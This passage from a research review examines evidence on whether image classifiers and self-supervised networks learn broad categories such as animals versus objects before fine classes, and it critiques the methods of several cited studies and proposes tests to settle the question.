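$$D_{ij}=\frac{1}{n_in_j}\sum_{u=1}^{n_i}\sum_{v=1}^{n_j}\big\lVert \mathbf h_u^{(i)}-\mathbf h_v^{(j)}\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathbf h_u^{(i)}$ is the representation of image $u$ in class $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of images in that class. If the merged labels alone determined the representations, a dog would end up as close to an aeroplane as to another dog.

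With the coarse labels, images from the same original class clustered first, and classes merged under one label, such as dogs and aeroplanes, came together later. With the fine labels, the images also formed ten clusters at one stage, matching the original classes, which the labels no longer named. The clusters that matched the new labels, five for the coarse labels and 20 for the fine ones, appeared after the network had stopped making errors on the training images.

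The late effect of the fine labels isn't surprising, because a network can learn labels set by a coin flip only by memorising each image. The coarse version is more informative, because the network separated dogs from aeroplanes even though the labels were easy to learn and didn't require it. The pictures must have caused this, presumably because the network needs different features to recognise a dog and an aeroplane, even when the correct answer is the same for both.

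The separation also remained after neural collapse. After 1,000 epochs, two images of dogs were still closer on average than a dog and an aeroplane. To test how much of the original classes remained, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu looked for two clusters within each merged label on a t-SNE map, trained a linear classifier to predict the clusters, and compared its answers on test images with the original ten classes. They matched more than 93% of the time. If the network had kept only the merged labels, the classifier would have had to choose at random between two classes and would have scored about 50%. t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, but exaggeration alone couldn't make them match the original classes so well.

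This is good evidence that pictures can create groups that the labels don't contain. It is less direct evidence that broad groups form before fine ones, because the ten original classes are all at one level. The distance maps also cover only epochs 20 to 350, and a broad division could have formed well before then. The same experiment could test the order if the researchers averaged the distances over animals and over vehicles at checkpoints from the first few epochs. Most of the merged labels combine animals with vehicles, so an early split between the two would have formed despite the labels.

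### Training without labels

In self-supervised learning, the network gets no category labels. A common method makes two altered versions of each picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to represent them alike. The network could do this by giving every picture the same representation, so the loss needs another term that keeps the representations spread out.

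Ben-Shaul, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, studied a method of this kind called VICReg on CIFAR-100. Its loss is

$$L=\lambda\,s(Z,Z')+\mu\big[v(Z)+v(Z')\big]+\nu\big[c(Z)+c(Z')\big],$$

where $Z$ and $Z'$ contain the representations of the two versions of a batch of pictures. The term $s$ is the squared distance between versions of the same picture. The terms $v$ penalise representations that vary too little, and the terms $c$ penalise entries of the representation that carry overlapping information. The constants $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\nu$ set the balance.

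They tracked single pictures, the 100 classes and the 20 official superclasses over 1,000 epochs. To track single pictures, they made 100 altered versions of each of 500 pictures and checked whether each version lay closest to the average for its own picture. By the end of training, nearly all the versions did. For the 100 classes, the same test gave an accuracy of about 41%, compared with 1% for guessing.

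Clustering by individual picture happened mostly near the start of training and then levelled off, while the classes and superclasses kept getting easier to distinguish until the end. So the network finished the finest level first, the reverse of the usual order in classifiers. This makes sense because the loss directly rewards matching versions of the same picture and does not involve classes. Accuracy on the classes kept rising after the pictures had formed clusters, and Ben-Shaul and colleagues attribute this mainly to the part of the loss that spreads the representations out.

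The study doesn't establish whether superclasses come before classes in this kind of training. Some of its curves show each accuracy divided by its value before training, which makes levels with a low starting accuracy appear to improve more. If probes on an untrained network scored 40% on superclasses and 20% on classes, the superclass score could grow at most 2.5-fold and the class score fivefold. CIFAR-100's superclasses are also loosely defined, which makes them a poor test of the broad level. A better test would be to train without labels on ImageNet and measure the animal and artifact groups at every checkpoint.

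Other self-supervised experiments offer a hint of a strong-to-weak order. *On the stepwise nature of self-supervised learning* (Simon, 2023) reports that the loss falls in steps under common self-supervised methods. The representations start at a single point, then spread along a line, then over a surface, and gain further dimensions with later steps. This resembles the separate modes in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. Researchers would have to compare the first dimension with the categories to find out whether it separates animals from objects, or light pictures from dark ones.

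### Colour, brightness and background

An early split between animals and objects could still come from differences in background, colour or brightness. Even the separation of merged classes in CIFAR-10 could begin this way, since aeroplanes often appear against the sky and dogs usually don't.

Verosky and Cheung (2024), in *Characteristics of the emergence of category selectivity in convolutional neural networks*, tested whether fully trained networks need such cues. They used greyscale pictures of animals and objects, with 12 to 16 kinds in each category and 16 pictures of each kind. Both categories included round and elongated shapes, and they used software to match low-level properties of the pictures. They tested two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other trained to match pictures with captions, a method called CLIP. Both still told animals from objects with 92% to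 98% accuracy.

Colour, overall shape and the matched image statistics therefore can't be the only basis for the distinction in a trained network. The distinction could still begin with them, because neither network in the experiment was an early checkpoint. A network might separate green pictures from grey ones in its first thousand steps and replace that distinction with better ones later.

When the researchers filtered the pictures to keep only coarse or only fine detail, the same networks' accuracy fell sharply, to between 53% and 80%, where guessing would give about 50%. Their representations mostly reflected whether a shape was round or elongated. The distinction therefore depends on image quality. The result doesn't show which frequencies the networks normally rely on, because filtered pictures are unlike the training pictures, and that difference alone could have lowered accuracy.

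The order across layers is another reason for caution. In both networks, layers near the input represented overall shape, and later layers represented the two categories. If networks also learn shape before category during training, the first broad groups on a map could be groups of similar shapes that happen to contain mostly animals or mostly objects.

Running the matched pictures through a series of early checkpoints would test this. If a checkpoint at step 700 separated ordinary photographs of animals and objects but was at chance on the matched ones, its early division would depend on cues that the matching removed. If it separated both sets equally well, low-level cues would be an unlikely explanation. Pasting animals onto indoor backgrounds and furniture onto grass would test the influence of the background, which using greyscale pictures alone doesn't remove.

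### Whether fine categories depend on broad ones

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) claim in *Scaffolded representation learning in deep networks* that the broad groups a network learns first act as a scaffold for later distinctions. This is a stronger claim than saying that networks learn broad categories first. A network might do that because broad categories are easier, without using them to learn anything else. The paper is a preprint and was still under review in May 2026.

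The researchers followed 55 training runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. According to their answers on Nature Portfolio's *Machine Learning Checklist*, the networks were a ResNet-18, a small vision transformer and a compact convolutional transformer, which combines convolution with a transformer. In all three types of network, features useful for the task in general came first, then features that grouped superclasses, and finally features that distinguished single classes.

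A feature here is a pattern that a sparse autoencoder finds in a layer's activations. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations for each input from a few patterns chosen from a large set. Stecher and colleagues describe how to follow features through training in a related study of language models, *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026). They train a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint, then match features whose activations on the same inputs have a correlation of at least 0.5. They count a feature as dead if it has no match at the next checkpoint, and as new if it has no match at the previous one.

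That threshold could affect what counts as a broad feature becoming narrower. Suppose a feature is fully active for a share $p_b$ of the images at one checkpoint, and only for a smaller part $p_f$ of the same images at the next. The correlation between the two is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{p_f(1-p_b)}{p_b(1-p_f)}}.$$

A CIFAR-100 superclass contains 5% of the images, and each of its classes contains 1%. If a feature for the superclass narrowed to one class between two checkpoints, the correlation between its old and new versions would be only 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, the method would record a death and a birth instead of linking the two. Narrowing first to two classes gives a correlation of 0.62, which is enough for a match. So if the image study used the same threshold, its count of features that became narrower would depend on how often it saved checkpoints. The three-phase order is less affected,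 because establishing it mainly requires counting the features of each kind at each checkpoint.

The checklist also mentions Granger causality, a test of whether one series of measurements helps predict another. In a simple version, one fits

$$y_t=a\,y_{t-1}+b\,x_{t-1}+e_t,$$

where $x$ could be the number of new superclass features, $y$ the number of new class features and $e$ the remaining error. If $b$ is clearly different from zero, earlier changes in $x$ help to predict $y$. But this doesn't show that superclass features caused the class features to form. A falling learning rate could affect both, with a longer delay for one than for the other.

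The more direct evidence comes from Stecher and colleagues, who found that corrupting the boundaries between superclasses impaired the later learning of classes. The abstract gives no details of the corruption, and the checklist lists comparisons between standard training and noise but doesn't specify the types of noise.

The details matter because wrong labels can harm fine learning directly. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. If a researcher gives 100 images of each class a label from another superclass, both their class and superclass labels are wrong. The network may then learn the classes less well because a fifth of its class labels are wrong, even if learning classes doesn't depend on learning superclasses.

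A useful comparison would give the same 100 images a wrong label from their own superclass. Each of the four other classes in the superclass would then receive about 25 of the images, compared with about one per class if the wrong labels were spread over the 95 classes in other superclasses. Errors inside the superclass should therefore interfere more directly with learning fine distinctions. If errors across superclasses still did more harm, we could reasonably conclude that the broad groups matter for learning the fine ones.

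The timing of the wrong labels is just as important. If they are still in use while the network learns its classes, it could perform poorly because of the current labels rather than because it learned the broad categories badly. Restoring the correct labels after the broad stage would help to separate these effects. The comparison network should then receive the same number of training steps with correct labels, so that the network given wrong labels isn't behind merely because it had fewer of them.

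Most of the merged CIFAR-10 labels put an animal and a vehicle together, but the original classes could still be recovered with high accuracy. Disrupting the broad groups in the labels therefore isn't enough to prevent finer groups from forming. The network may still have formed a broad division from the pictures, so the experiment doesn't rule out that finer groups depend on broad ones. Some of the linear networks of Cao and colleagues learned every category without a broad-to-fine order, which is another reason to doubt that the order is always necessary.

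Unlike the image study, the language-model study also tests how removing features from a network affects its loss. In Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, removing 51 features that had persisted through most of training increased the loss by 0.90. Removing 49 similarly broad features that hadn't persisted increased it by 0.57, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The difference was clearer in a larger model, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14.

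However, most of the damage in the smaller model came from removing features that respond to fragments of characters and similar artefacts of how the model splits text. Removing only the persistent features with reasonably clear meanings had almost no effect. This gives little support to the idea that broad categories of meaning are essential, even in language models. Removing features at the end of training also shows only that the finished network uses them, not that its other features needed them to develop.

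### What a curriculum can save

Stecher and colleagues also tried the opposite of corruption, a curriculum that builds the superclass groups first. They report that it reduced "differentiation cost" 6.7-fold, kept accuracy nearly the same and halved overfitting, the tendency to do better on training images than on new ones. The checklist mentions a comparison of seven curricula.

The abstract doesn't define differentiation cost, so we can't tell whether the 6.7-fold reduction means fewer epochs or less computing. The curriculum could have just moved work from one stage of training to another. Suppose training normally makes 1,000 changes to a network's features, 850 to build the superclasses and 150 to distinguish classes within them. If a curriculum made the first 850 changes before counting began, the count would fall to 150, a 6.7-fold reduction, even though the total was still 1,000.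 Comparing the total number of training steps and feature changes in both conditions would show whether this happened.

The slight drop in accuracy is easier to interpret. If learning fine classes depended heavily on having well-formed broad groups, forming those groups in advance might be expected to raise accuracy. The drop fits a network that already forms adequate broad groups during ordinary training, so that providing them earlier makes the later stage smoother but doesn't improve the final classifier.

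Brust and Denzler had found a similar pattern by a different route. Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Integrating Domain Knowledge*, gave the network the hierarchy and the fine classes together. Their labels contain a 1 for the correct class and for each of its ancestors in WordNet. The network learns to estimate the probability of each category given that its parent applies. When a category $s$ has a single parent $s'$, its probability for image $x$ is

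$$P(s\mid x)=P(s\mid x,s')\,P(s'\mid x).$$

If the network gives a picture a probability of 0.9 for "animal", 0.8 for "dog" given that it is an animal, and 0.5 for "terrier" given that it is a dog, the probability of "terrier" is $0.9\times0.8\times0.5$, or 0.36. Each part of the network's output only has to distinguish between categories with the same parent. The loss leaves out categories irrelevant to an image, so a picture of a ship doesn't train the distinction between terriers and spaniels.

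This produced a large early advantage on CIFAR-100. After 500 steps, a little over one epoch, the hierarchical classifier identified the class of 10.7% of validation images, compared with 2.8% for an ordinary classifier. The ordinary one needed another 1,600 steps to catch up. But the gap had almost disappeared by halfway through training, and the hierarchical classifier finished at 54.6% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for the ordinary one.

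The early gain applies to the fine classes themselves, so information about broad categories can speed up fine learning. The final result suggests that, given more time, the network can learn what fine classification requires without that information. Fine learning may use broad features even when the labels don't name them.

Part of the gain could also come from the loss. Both classifiers used squared error, and one-hot labels are almost all zeros. A network can make its error fairly small by predicting near zero for everything, which teaches it little about the classes. The hierarchical labels have more 1s, and the loss leaves out many of their zeros. Training with a shuffled tree of the same shape would keep these advantages but remove the real categories, so any difference in results between the two trees would come from the categories.

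On ImageNet, the gain remained when training stopped. A ResNet-50 reached 54.2% with the hierarchy and 49.1% without it, averaged over three starting points. Brust and Denzler describe the training as converged, but it lasted only 234,375 steps of 64 images each, or just under 12 epochs. Malashin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 200 epochs, and it reached 79%. Because Brust and Denzler's run was so short, the gap could be an early advantage that would have narrowed with more training, as it did on CIFAR-100.

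### Networks trained on eight broad classes

If broad groups don't come from fine labels, a network should be able to learn those groups from very few distinct labels. *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) compares networks trained on ImageNet pictures labeled with 2 to 64 classes with networks trained on the usual 1,000.

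The broad classes came from the principal components of an existing network's representations of all the training images. The images were split at the median of the first component, then at the median of the second, and so on, so three splits give $2^3=8$ classes. Each of these eight-class labels carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 bits for a label from 1,000 equally common classes. The main experiments used CLIP or AlexNet to make the splits, then trained new networks from random starting weights.

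The comparison with people used 4.7 million judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out. Earlier researchers had used these to estimate how similar people find each pair of 1,854 kinds of object. Mehta and Bonner ranked the pairs from most to least different, once for people and once for each network, and correlated the two rankings. For each network, they used the layer that matched the human data best on a separate set of objects.

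A simple convolutional network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes agreed with people better than the same kind of network trained on 1,000 classes. The advantage held for 82% of kinds of object and was largest on average for living things. Networks trained on broad classes with only about 10,000 pictures also did better than the 1,000-class network trained on the full dataset. In larger networks, including a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, training on broad classes did as well as or better than training on fine ones.

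On a plot of the first two principal components, animals, food and vehicles formed distinct groups in the eight-class network and in the human data, but they were much more mixed in the 1,000-class network. Fine labels are therefore unnecessary for broad structure, and may make it less prominent by the end of training, which would fit with neural collapse. A good test would be to measure the 1,000-class network's agreement with people at successive checkpoints. If agreement rose early and then fell, training on fine labels would be weakening a structure the network once had.

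One problem with using the CLIP-derived labels as evidence is that CLIP had already learned from many pictures and captions, and its knowledge could pass to the new network through the eight classes. To check this, Mehta and Bonner also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these still agreed with human judgements better than the 1,000-class network did, though somewhat less well than the one trained on CLIP-derived classes. The handmade classes don't depend on a pretrained network, but people chose the distinctions because they matter in human vision.

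The choice of broad classes also mattered. Classes based on splits of the raw pixels mostly reflect brightness and contrast. Training on them produced representations that matched activity in higher visual areas of the brain less well than those of an untrained network, so using a small number of labels isn't enough by itself to improve the match. This is also modest evidence against the idea that low-level cues naturally develop into categories such as "animal", since a network trained to separate pictures by such cues didn't develop a similar organisation.

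The human comparison gives a lot of weight to broad distinctions. Only 205 of the 1,854 kinds of object are living things, so 11% of the comparisons for a dog, for example, are with other living things. A network could do well on the remaining 89% without telling one animal from another. A network trained on eight classes may therefore agree better with people and still not have learned everything it would from 1,000. Mehta and Bonner accept that fine recognition requires further training and suggest starting with broad classes and adding finer ones later.
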